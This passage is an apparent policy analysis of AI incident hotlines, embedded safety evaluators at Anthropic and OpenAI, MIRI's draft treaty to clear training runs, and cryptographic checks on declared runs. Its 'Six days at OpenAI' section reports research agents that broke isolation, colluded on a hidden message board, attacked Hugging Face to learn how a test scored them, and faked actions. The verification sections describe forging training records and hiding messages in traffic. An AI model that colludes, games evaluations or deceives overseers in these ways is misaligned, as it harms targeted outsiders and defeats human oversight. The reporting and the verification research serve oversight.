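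China's government has more authority over its companies, but Lee and Hedlin argue that it lacks expertise where it needs it. Its internet regulator already requires safety tests and safeguards against loss of control, but shares oversight with several ministries and agencies, some of which lack technical staff. Many of the best-qualified people work at private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models or inspect its internal records.

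Lee and Hedlin therefore want the United States to make testing of advanced models mandatory and to have an industry body or government agency choose and pay outside auditors. They want China's internet regulator to set the reporting rules and technical bodies to develop the tests. Starting with these reforms seems sounder than first negotiating the wording of an alert, because a government that learns of an accident from the news can't give timely warning of it, however good the channel is.

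The EU may learn of some incidents before the US or Chinese government does, because American and Chinese providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents to the AI Office.

### How much the relationship will bear

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that cooperation is difficult because the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still sees the dialogue as a way to build confidence and help both governments understand the risks. Chan thinks the American lead helps, because Trump's confidence in it makes him freer to approve talks. But Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

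Sun is more hopeful about the channel because he thinks it requires only an admission that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust. Named contacts, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures would help each side work out the facts and the other's intentions early in a crisis. Manoj Harjani, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, agrees that the channel is easily achievable, but he doubts whether the two governments will use it well and notes that it does not include the companies.

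McGuire's caution and Sun's hope are compatible when it comes to accident warnings, because both sides can gain from them without slowing their research. Governments are harder to persuade to give notice of a planned training run, since the details could help a competitor or a saboteur. An incident channel that worked well would not show that the two governments were ready to exchange notices of training runs.

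### Unanswered calls

Earlier direct lines between the two countries have not worked reliably. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war against Yugoslavia. The United States called the bombing an accident, but American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts afterwards.

In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon similarly asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. Its defence ministry said Washington had not created the right atmosphere. China had also cancelled several regular military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. These included meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which deals with safety at sea and in the air. The maritime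 talks have since resumed, and officials held their annual session in Shanghai in November 2026, according to Arab News' *China, US hold annual maritime military safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

Belgrade is an uncomfortable precedent for the AI channel. If an American AI agent damaged a Chinese hospital, Washington would again have to explain an accident to a government whose people it had harmed. An angry government may refuse a call to show displeasure or to avoid looking weak at home. A written alert, like the missile launch notices Washington and Moscow send each other, would avoid part of this problem because the receiving government could read it and act on it without agreeing to talk. But if the recipient refused to reply, the sender still wouldn't know whether it had been believed.

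### Better equipment or a third country

CATALINK, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, the American non-profit where Kelly, Mishra and Murphy work, aims to build a resilient global communications system to prevent conflicts from starting or escalating. Such a system would help if an AI-driven cyberattack had disabled ordinary networks, which is when the two governments might most need to talk, but it would not have helped in 2023, when China refused to take the call.

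A third country could in principle carry the alerts instead. Switzerland relayed messages between Washington and Tehran for decades after they broke off relations in 1980. But the United States and China have embassies in each other's capitals, so they don't need a relay just to make contact. Both governments describe their AI channel as bilateral. Yuyuan Tantian wants more countries to have a voice in AI governance, but that demand is about making rules and doesn't give other countries a role in passing on alerts.

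A relay in Singapore or Geneva, or at the UN, would therefore have to offer something that a direct line lacks. The simplest addition would be an independent record of when each alert arrived, so that neither government could later deny having received a warning or falsely claim to have sent one. The relay would add a little delay and become a target for spies. It would also have no more information than the sender about whether the incident was an accident, and would need access to the company's logs and engineers to judge that.

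## Outside evaluators inside rival AI companies

Outsiders would need access inside an AI company to judge whether an incident there was an accident or whether a training run matched its notice. A few research organisations already have such access. The best established is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and whether they might act against their developers' wishes. It has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes it the closest thing the industry has to a go-between.

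In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. But on 5 October both companies were still negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report based on people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and within days the company had become more flexible.

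The terms of METR's access to Anthropic were announced on 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR reports to the public, and Anthropic can't veto its publications. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

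NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of evaluator access, with METR alone at the top. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs approval to publish. Faculty, which belongs to the consultancy Accenture, is also at an early stage.

The exclusion of architecture would matter if anyone wanted METR to check a declared run. That exclusion probably covers the number of parameters, which METR would need to estimate compute from parameters and tokens. METR would instead have to use the number of chips and the hours they ran. Anthropic regards information about compute and training as commercially sensitive, so METR might see those figures but not be free to publish them.

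### OpenAI's narrower terms

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour by the model in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice. Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

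These terms fall well short of employee-level access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) points out that the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He still thinks the four are good choices and is glad the work is happening. He quotes three former OpenAI safety researchers who are harsher and see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

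Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the teams' members and picks which staff they may speak to. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR had already investigated OpenAI once, after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is unusually open about how that investigation was done. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

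OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and added one of the seven questions. The three outside evaluators could study what the agents did and how they reasoned. The agreement did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

OpenAI first searched for signs of the intrusion and gave the researchers about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. The researchers pointed out gaps, and on the third visit OpenAI gave them the results of a broader search, bringing the total to about 1,300. They also had the contents of an unauthorised message board that the agents had used. To test whether the transcripts were complete, they took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents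 in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

Any inspector who has to work from records chosen by the other side could use this technique to detect missing transcripts, since a missing transcript leaves messages with no apparent author. It is weaker against deliberate deception when the inspected company supplies both sets of records, as OpenAI did here.

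The investigation found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how an automated test would score them. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released.

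But the researchers could not run the unreleased model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, or search OpenAI's systems. OpenAI assured them that the transcripts were unredacted. The researchers saw no sign of redaction, but about 7% of the transcripts contained actions that the agents had faked. There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They found that it made mistakes, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

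OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report beyond the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some context about how the research model was trained and used. The authors say they disclosed in the report any other cuts important to their conclusions. However, a rival worried about training runs might most want to see the missing context about training.

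### How independent are they?

METR has more serious problems than money. Donations fund it, and METR's *Updates* reports commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It takes no payment for its assessments, though it does accept free use of the companies' models, worth about $400,000 in the Hugging Face investigation. Anthropic says its evaluators must be economically independent. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* gives owning no shares and taking no funding as examples. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz compares its work to contracting and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion.

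The companies choose their evaluators and, because access is voluntary, can presumably stop inviting them. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has a downside. Wijk and colleagues at METR partly confirm this. They write that they were conscious of the risk of discouraging developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement when drafting and redacting. They stand by their conclusions, but readers cannot tell how much the pressure changed the text.

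Publication rights vary widely, even for the same evaluator. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the post (METR, 2026). Apollo may not publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

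The evaluators' main answer to their critics is that, although they can't always publish the evidence, they can tell readers where it is missing. METR has promised to describe the limits of its work at Anthropic, and has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff. In a public letter, more than 200 signatories go further and demand protection from retaliation. Disclosing gaps in the evidence helps readers decide how far to trust a report, but it is less useful to a rival that needs the missing fact.

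Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but Krell replies that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of practice. John Strand, another security specialist quoted in the article, calls the arrangement the oversight people have been asking for. Krell seems right about the present team, although six people might be enough for a narrower job, such as following one declared run.

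### The White House accord and the states

The one-page accord that President Trump and AI executives signed on 29 September makes independent evaluation one of its four safety measures. It sets no standard for how evaluators should do the work, and Trump has called it only "morally binding". OpenAI says its November agreements fulfil its commitments under the accord, which may well be true, since the lack of a standard makes the accord easy to satisfy. Trump had also signed an executive order in June requesting a month of access to developers' advanced models before publication, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), but most of the training is over by then.

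State law could make evaluation harder to refuse. Illinois's SB 315 includes an audit requirement for large developers. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is less demanding. It requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but a company could comply by reporting that none did.

Even a compulsory audit may not achieve much if the law is vague about access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) object that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, and they propose a common scale for describing what access evaluators get. A law would also have to specify who picks the auditor. Lee and Hedlin propose that an industry body or government agency choose and pay auditors, which would address Chowdhury's objection more directly than any promise of editorial freedom.

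### Checking a rival's run or pause

If Anthropic wanted to confirm that OpenAI was training the model it had declared, METR's new assignment would come fairly close to an inspection. METR may sample checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and read the model's attempts at tasks along with OpenAI's monitoring records. METR could probably tell from these that the run took place and how the model changed. But its job is to find misbehaviour by the model, not to measure compute, and nobody has asked it to report to Anthropic.

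A pause is harder to confirm, because the evaluator has to be sure that nothing is training anywhere. Six people with employee-level access might notice a large secret run, because it would occupy many engineers and chips. They would still depend on the company's records unless they had technical proof of what its clusters had computed.

METR has experience keeping competitors' secrets separate. For a report published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models. It wrote a private report for each company, and each approved the non-public evidence that could appear in the public version, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality and keeps the most sensitive information within separate groups of its staff. This year, attackers stole a key to public models and later probed METR's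 systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Embedded evaluators could also pass a very short message between two companies, for example that neither had trained anything above an agreed size that month. But one measure under discussion to prevent leaks would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If it applied to whole organisations, no single organisation could vouch for both companies.

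Rivals have also tested each other's models directly. Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of such safety tests in August 2025, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports. The models were public, so neither company learned much about what the other was training. Anthropic had recently cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to its Claude models for breaking its terms of use, but chose to keep allowing access for evaluation and safety work, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic διακόπτει την πρόσβαση της OpenAI στα μοντέλα Claude*.

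Anthropic (2023) had earlier proposed something closer to a notification system in comments to the US government. Developers would enter large training runs in a confidential registry before starting them, listing the model's specifications, computing infrastructure, planned completion date and safety plans. Each developer would register with its home government, which would give that government early warning, but a rival abroad would learn nothing unless the governments had agreed to share entries.

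### What competitors may agree

Even if evaluators could confirm a pause, American companies might break the law by agreeing to one. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Two developers that agreed to stop training for three months could be accused of agreeing to limit output, which competition authorities especially dislike. Good intentions might not be a defense, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

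Agreements on how to test models, or on what evaluators may see, are easier to defend under antitrust law because each company remains free to train what it likes. Using an intermediary doesn't remove the antitrust risk, since a court can treat a body that passes plans between competitors as part of a conspiracy among them. Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular arrangement, and Congress could create an exemption.

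A company that decided on its own to pause, and let METR confirm the pause publicly, would run much less legal risk. Its rivals would know about the pause but would be free to keep training.

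## A draft treaty that clears training runs in advance

Evaluators inside a company can report on a training run, but they can't stop it from starting. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has drafted a treaty under which no sizeable run could start without permission. The two published versions contain the most detailed written clearance procedure.

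The earlier version, MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. According to MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, members of Congress and others had asked for concrete proposals. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI released the later version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025.

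MIRI wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for a halt does not exist. Readers who reject a halt can still ask whether the procedure would let two rivals clear each other's runs. *The Closing Window*, also from MIRI, argues that slowing or steering AI would take largely the same monitoring as halting it. This is plausible for counting chips and checking what they do, but parts of the clearance procedure make sense only alongside a halt.

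### A run small enough to clear

Both drafts ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need clearance, and smaller runs need no report. The upper limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for notices and about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. The 66-day run in earlier sections could not get clearance because it is 36 times the limit.

Suppose instead that an American company plans a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to train a model with 8 billion parameters on about 10 trillion tokens. With 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, the run would take about 15 days.

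To use 5 × 10²³ FLOP, the company would have to be training a new model, because both drafts limit post-training to 10²³ FLOP and count any further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP each by mid-2025. Developers have released the parameters of many of these, so a treaty can't stop people from using them, but it can forbid large modifications.

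The company also couldn't easily avoid the procedure by training on unmonitored chips. Every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Even at an optimistic speed, 16 H100s would need about a year for this run. The later draft limits the memory of unmonitored clusters to make it harder to spread a run over many small ones.

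### From the report to the pause order

Under the book version, the American government would report the run to a new International Superintelligence Agency before training started. The report would include all the training code and an estimate of the run's FLOP. The government would also have to give the agency's staff supervised access to the training data, with a log of who saw what and protection against copying. If the staff didn't get enough access, the agency could refuse the run for that reason alone.

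The agency would also approve some small changes in advance. Engineers may need to adjust a run that becomes unstable, for example by changing the parameters less at each step, and they can't wait weeks for permission. They could make an approved change immediately and report it. Neither draft provides a fast procedure for unforeseen changes.

If the agency did not respond within 30 days, the training run would count as approved. This would protect the company if the agency had too few staff, but an agency that wanted to stall could extend the period as often as it liked by giving notice that it needed more time. The American government could appeal to the agency's director or its Executive Council against excessive delays.

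During the run, the agency could monitor training and ask for checkpoints, including the finished model. If it saw worrying capabilities or behaviour, it could order a pause until it considered the run safe to continue. It could also pause a whole class of runs.

A pause order might come too late, because if a checkpoint shows a dangerous capability, a model with that capability already exists and the company can copy it. *The Closing Window* points out that even an honest state might be unable to prove to others that it had deleted every copy, since the parameters of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. Any checkpoints the agency had requested would be further copies to guard.

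The later draft keeps most of these steps. The government still reports the run beforehand and includes the code and a FLOP estimate. The rules on supervised access, small changes, checkpoints and pauses are almost word for word the same. The report must now also include the training data, though staff may have to review it at the site.

An American and a Chinese inspector at the training facility must both approve the run in writing before it starts, and silence no longer counts as consent. Either inspector can refuse or demand changes. They may not take data or storage devices away. They must check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, which is new in this version. An unfamiliar technique would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

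An inspector could therefore block the run by never answering. The draft gives inspectors only one test to apply, the approved list, but it doesn't limit them to that test or require them to explain a refusal.

### A confidential agency or a body run by the rivals

The agency in the book version resembles a UN organisation. Every member state has a vote in its general conference. The 15-member Executive Council has five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members. Nobody has a veto, and most decisions need only a majority.

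This agency would keep declared runs confidential. It would tell the Chinese government nothing about the American company's run unless it decided that the run violated the treaty. It would then give every member state enough information to judge the violation for itself. Unlike the EU's procedure, the treaty's article on training doesn't provide for a hearing before the agency shares this information, so a wrongly accused company might lose secrets before it could object.

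In the later draft, the reports go to a Coalition Technical Body, which an Executive Council supervises. The council's only initial members are the United States and China, and each can veto the body's decisions. The body must give both governments all the information it receives or generates, unfiltered, to help them verify compliance themselves.

The Chinese government would therefore see the American company's training code. It probably wouldn't get the model, because another article bars states from accessing models they did not train unless the owner agrees. But the technical body can request checkpoints, and the draft doesn't specify whether the body should treat a checkpoint as information to pass on or as a model to protect.

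Scher and colleagues give reasons for the newer design but don't present them as criticisms of the earlier one. They argue that no AI agreement can work without both the United States and China, so power over the agreement should reflect this. The agreement can also adapt faster if fewer states have to consent to changes. They believe that both governments will insist on judging compliance themselves. The newer design centralises as little as possible and leaves existing intelligence work alone. Their precedents include the INF and START treaties on nuclear missiles, in which Washington and Moscow each did their own verification.

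Because the United States and China lead in AI by a substantial margin, MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still proposes an agreement between them that other countries join later. Abecassis, one of Scher's co-authors, has since compared the arrangement to a defensive military coalition of former enemies against an urgent common threat. Sharing everything makes sense in such a coalition, but it is much harder to accept for governments that see each other as the threat, as they do in the theory of mutual sabotage described in the first section.

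The argument that each government will want its own evidence is convincing. A state that fears for its survival is unlikely to settle for an agency's assurances. But evidence about the chips and the size of the run might be enough, so the argument doesn't show that the state needs the other side's code.

### If one side suspects a hidden run

Suppose Chinese satellites spot a second building that looks like an undeclared data centre. Under both drafts, China would notify the United States of its concern, and the United States would have to acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain the building within five days.

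If this didn't settle the matter, China could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The United States would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the council's approval. Until then, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year, by inspectors whom both it and the accuser had approved.

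The book version lets a majority of the 15-member council order the inspection. The later draft requires a unanimous vote, so the United States could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, but China still wouldn't know what was in the building.

Read literally, the later draft has the same problem with pause orders. Either government can veto any decision of the technical body, so the American government could veto an order to pause an American run. China could prevent the run by refusing approval before it started, but might have no way under the clearance rules to stop it later.

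Both drafts allow a state to take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes, if there is credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty. These are a last resort, after measures such as sanctions. In the later draft, the state must publicly explain the action's purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and the other members agree not to treat a measured action as a provocation.

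These provisions in effect allow, under set rules, the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect to happen anyway. Scher and colleagues make the threat explicit because they think clear incentives deter better. But a government that had signed the treaty might well still retaliate if its data centre were bombed.

### An agency modelled on the IAEA

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency to help AI development continue safely. He models it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes nuclear energy and inspects nuclear facilities. The new agency would likewise spread the benefits of advanced AI, set standards for developing it, and check that countries followed them.

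National regulators, not the agency, would clear training runs, and they might eventually require a developer to show that a planned run was acceptably safe. The agency would reassure each country that the others weren't undercutting the common standard. Belfield has in mind runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, a threshold he expects to rise, so the 15-day and 66-day runs would both fall below it.

Belfield would introduce checks gradually. The agency would begin by checking whether companies had published what they promised to, and would then try remote monitoring that doesn't reveal the content of a computation. Inspections would come last and cover only the largest clusters. Inspectors might open randomly chosen racks to check for tampering with the monitoring equipment. Belfield is cautious partly because the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against a system for verifying the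 ban on biological weapons, for fear of losing trade secrets.

Countries would have a strong reason to join, because under a companion treaty members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards.

Critics of the comparison with nuclear energy object that states disagree about how dangerous AI is, that software is intangible, and that the IAEA has failed. Belfield answers that tests of new models will provide evidence about the danger, and that most assessments of the IAEA are favourable. His best answer is that although a finished model may be intangible, training one takes a lot of expensive equipment and electricity. If growth continued, a leading run in 2030 could need five gigawatts, about as much as a city of a million people. The tests are less likely to end the political disagreement, since governments can accept the same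 results and still differ over how to respond.

Belfield expects that China would probably not join, because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to American chip export controls and American fears of espionage. Without China, the agency could reassure American allies about each other, but it could not reassure the United States and China about each other. He notes that the chip treaty would give China a way to regain access if others could verify its compliance. His agency would start with American allies and perhaps admit China later, while MIRI's later draft starts with the United States and China and then invites all other countries.

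### Delay and leaked methods

In the book version, the company might wait 30 days for permission to do 15 days of training. Meanwhile, it could use its chips to run existing models for customers, which both drafts allow. The delay would be a bigger problem for researchers, who often use the results of one run to plan the next.

The number of runs to clear could also be large. Sixteen H100s can reach the 10²² FLOP threshold in about a week, so small companies as well as the leading developers would need permission. The later draft would require an American and a Chinese inspector on site for each of those runs. Both drafts allow exemptions, or a presumption of approval, for work such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, which would reduce the work of clearing runs. A treaty that covered only the largest runs would involve far fewer. Belfield thinks regulators could concentrate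 on five to ten companies, each of which trains a leading model only once or twice a year.

Leaks are hard to avoid under the later draft because its sharing rule gives the code to both governments. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could expose sensitive information and that the agreement would give up America's lead in AI. The ban on removing data helps a little, but inspectors can still remember useful ideas they see.

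A better defence is that the code should contain few valuable secrets if the run uses only approved techniques. A rival that did learn something useful couldn't legally apply it to a run above the ceiling. The training data would still be worth stealing.

This defence depends on the halt. If a treaty let companies keep competing with ever larger runs, their code would contain the improvements that put them ahead, and few would let a rival government read it. The confidential agency from the book version would suit such a treaty better, if both governments could get enough evidence of their own to trust it.

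### Refusals and vetoes

Under the later draft, China could refuse every American run, and the United States could do the same to China. Each government might hold back for fear of retaliation, or together they might block all training above 10²² FLOP. MIRI can tolerate this outcome because in a deadlock the run doesn't start and the limits don't change. Governments that want their AI industries to grow would consider it a serious defect. Admitting more countries to the council would make deadlock over the rules more likely, because each new member would get a veto.

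Majority voting avoids this problem, but if all 15 members of the book version's council voted, eight could overrule both the United States and China, including on where to set the limits. Scher and colleagues recognise that powerful states will join only if the agreement serves their security and economic interests. Neither government would probably let other countries decide what its companies may train.

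A narrower right of refusal might be easier to accept. For example, an inspector could have two weeks to object and would have to name the unapproved technique or missing data. This would combine the joint inspection of the later draft with the deadline of the book version. The two governments would also have to agree on the approved list in advance, which could be just as difficult, but they wouldn't have to repeat the argument for every run.

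### Better algorithms

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in about four years a run of 10²² FLOP, too small to require a report, could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. *The Closing Window* gives estimates ranging up to a factor of 60 a year, which would shorten that time to less than 14 months.

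Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have cut the necessary compute by a factor of about seven on its own.

Both drafts allow the head of the technical staff to lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. If the ceiling fell to 3 × 10²³ FLOP while the company's 15-day run was under way, the run would cross the new ceiling on about the ninth day. Neither draft settles whether a run that already had clearance could finish.

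Lowering thresholds alone would not be enough for long, because inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters and eventually ordinary computers. MIRI therefore wants to ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think it is necessary here. They would verify the ban partly by interviewing researchers, and estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff.

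Such a ban is probably the hardest part of the plan to accept for anyone who doesn't share MIRI's aim. Without it, a clearance system could still cover the largest runs, since a developer with better algorithms would presumably want to use them on its biggest cluster. But it would miss unexpectedly capable models trained with less compute. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times MIRI's ceiling but less than half the EU's threshold.

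## Checking a declared run without seeing its secrets

Under MIRI's later draft, the Chinese government would receive an American company's training code. Researchers have been working on ways to check a run that would not require the company to hand over its code. They call the company the prover, because it has to show that its run matches the notice. The verifier, which could be the rival government or an intermediary that government trusts, would learn little more than whether the run passed.

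Most of these schemes use the same basic method. The company keeps a detailed record of its training and gives the verifier a fingerprint of the record, which would reveal any later change to it. The verifier picks a few short stretches of the run at random, and computers that both sides trust rerun them to check that the results match the record. Hengrui Jia and colleagues described this kind of rerun in 2021 under the name proof-of-learning. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed using reruns, together with chips that log their own activity, to enforce rules on large training runs. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) point out in *SciCheck* that a cheater can sometimes forge a passable record for less than honest training would cost. Reruns alone are therefore not enough, and newer designs add other evidence.

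### Fixing the record in advance

The company could divide the 66-day run from the first section, which uses 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s, into 10,000 segments of about nine and a half minutes each. Following Nguyen and colleagues, it would save the parameters at the start and end of each segment, the internal state of the training software, and the order in which the software read the data.

The company then runs every file through a hash function, a standard procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single number in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same string. To cover all the files with one string, the company hashes the strings in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one string remains. When it later reveals one of 10,000 files, it needs only 14 of the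 intermediate strings to prove that the file was included from the beginning.

The final string is the cryptographic commitment. The verifier must have it before choosing which segments to check, or the company could alter those segments first. The company would also commit to its code and training data before the run starts, so that it can't swap them later.

A neutral intermediary could safely keep these strings. If the company had mixed a secret random number into each file, a thief who stole the strings couldn't use them to test guesses about the files' contents, and so would learn nothing about the model.

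The company's own storage is a bigger problem. At 12 bytes per parameter, each saved state of a 400-billion-parameter model takes about 5 terabytes, so 10,000 of them would fill about 50 petabytes. Nguyen and colleagues reduce this by committing one epoch (one pass through the training data) at a time. The verifier chooses which segments of that epoch to check, and the company then deletes the saved states it no longer needs. This cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in their tests. Large language models see most of their data only once, so a day of training, or about 150 segments, would be a more practical unit. But the company would then learn some of the verifier's choices during the run, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens the check.

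### Recording the traffic

A commitment shows that the company hasn't changed its record, but the record may have been false from the start. Network taps, devices that copy or fingerprint the data passing through a cable, provide evidence outside the company's control.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The taps hash everything that goes in or out. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the company stores the data. If the verifier later asks about a hash, the company has to produce the matching data for the trusted computers to examine.

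The company might suspect that a tap was secretly copying its data, while the verifier might suspect that the company was smuggling information past it. Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid any processor that both sides have to trust. They use optical splitters, passive components that divide the light in a fibre, to give each side a copy of what the other's equipment sends. The company can recalculate every hash sent to the verifier and confirm that nothing else is leaving. The device also removes unnecessary variation in the format and timing of outgoing traffic, which could otherwise hide a message.

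These taps are meant to stop the company from getting the results of secret computation out of the building, not to prevent the computation itself. They only work if every connection passes through them, so inspectors from both sides would have to examine the site at the start and monitor it continuously afterwards. The legitimate output of AI models also varies slightly for innocent reasons, which leaves some room for hidden information. Cankaya and colleagues consider this the most important problem still to solve.

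Taps between the chips inside the cluster would show more directly what the chips are computing. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the strongest version would require manufacturers to redesign the networking hardware around the chips. The company would also have to leave the traffic unencrypted or share the encryption keys.

### How many segments to repeat

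Neither side should be able to steer the choice of segments, so the two sides can choose them with a digital coin flip. Each side commits to a secret number, then both reveal their numbers and a computer combines them. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose its number at random.

Suppose a share f of the segments is false. One random check misses the falsification with probability 1 − f, and k checks all miss it with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one false segment is therefore

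1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If 5% of the segments are false, 60 checks catch the company with probability 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If only 1% are false, 60 checks catch it 45% of the time, and the verifier would need 299 checks to reach 95%. In general, 95% confidence takes about 3/f checks, where f is the fraction of segments that are false. In Cankaya and colleagues' example, 3,200 checks detect 0.1% falsification with 96% probability. The number of checks needed hardly depends on how many segments the run has.

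The verifier has to decide how small a falsification to look for. Five per cent of the 66-day run is 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost twice the ceiling on a whole training run in MIRI's drafts. Looking for 10²⁴ FLOP of false work, or f = 2.8%, would take 107 checks.

Repeating sixty segments would take only 0.6% of the run's compute, or about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP. A trusted data centre with 1,000 H100s at the same 40% utilisation could do this in a little over six days, or repeat 107 segments in about eleven. Shorter segments would reduce the work, but the company would have to save the model's state more often.

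The formula assumes that a rerun always exposes a false segment. If it does so only with probability p, the effective share of false segments falls from f to p × f. At p = 0.8, 60 checks would catch 5% falsification 91% of the time instead of 95%.

### A data centre that both sides guard

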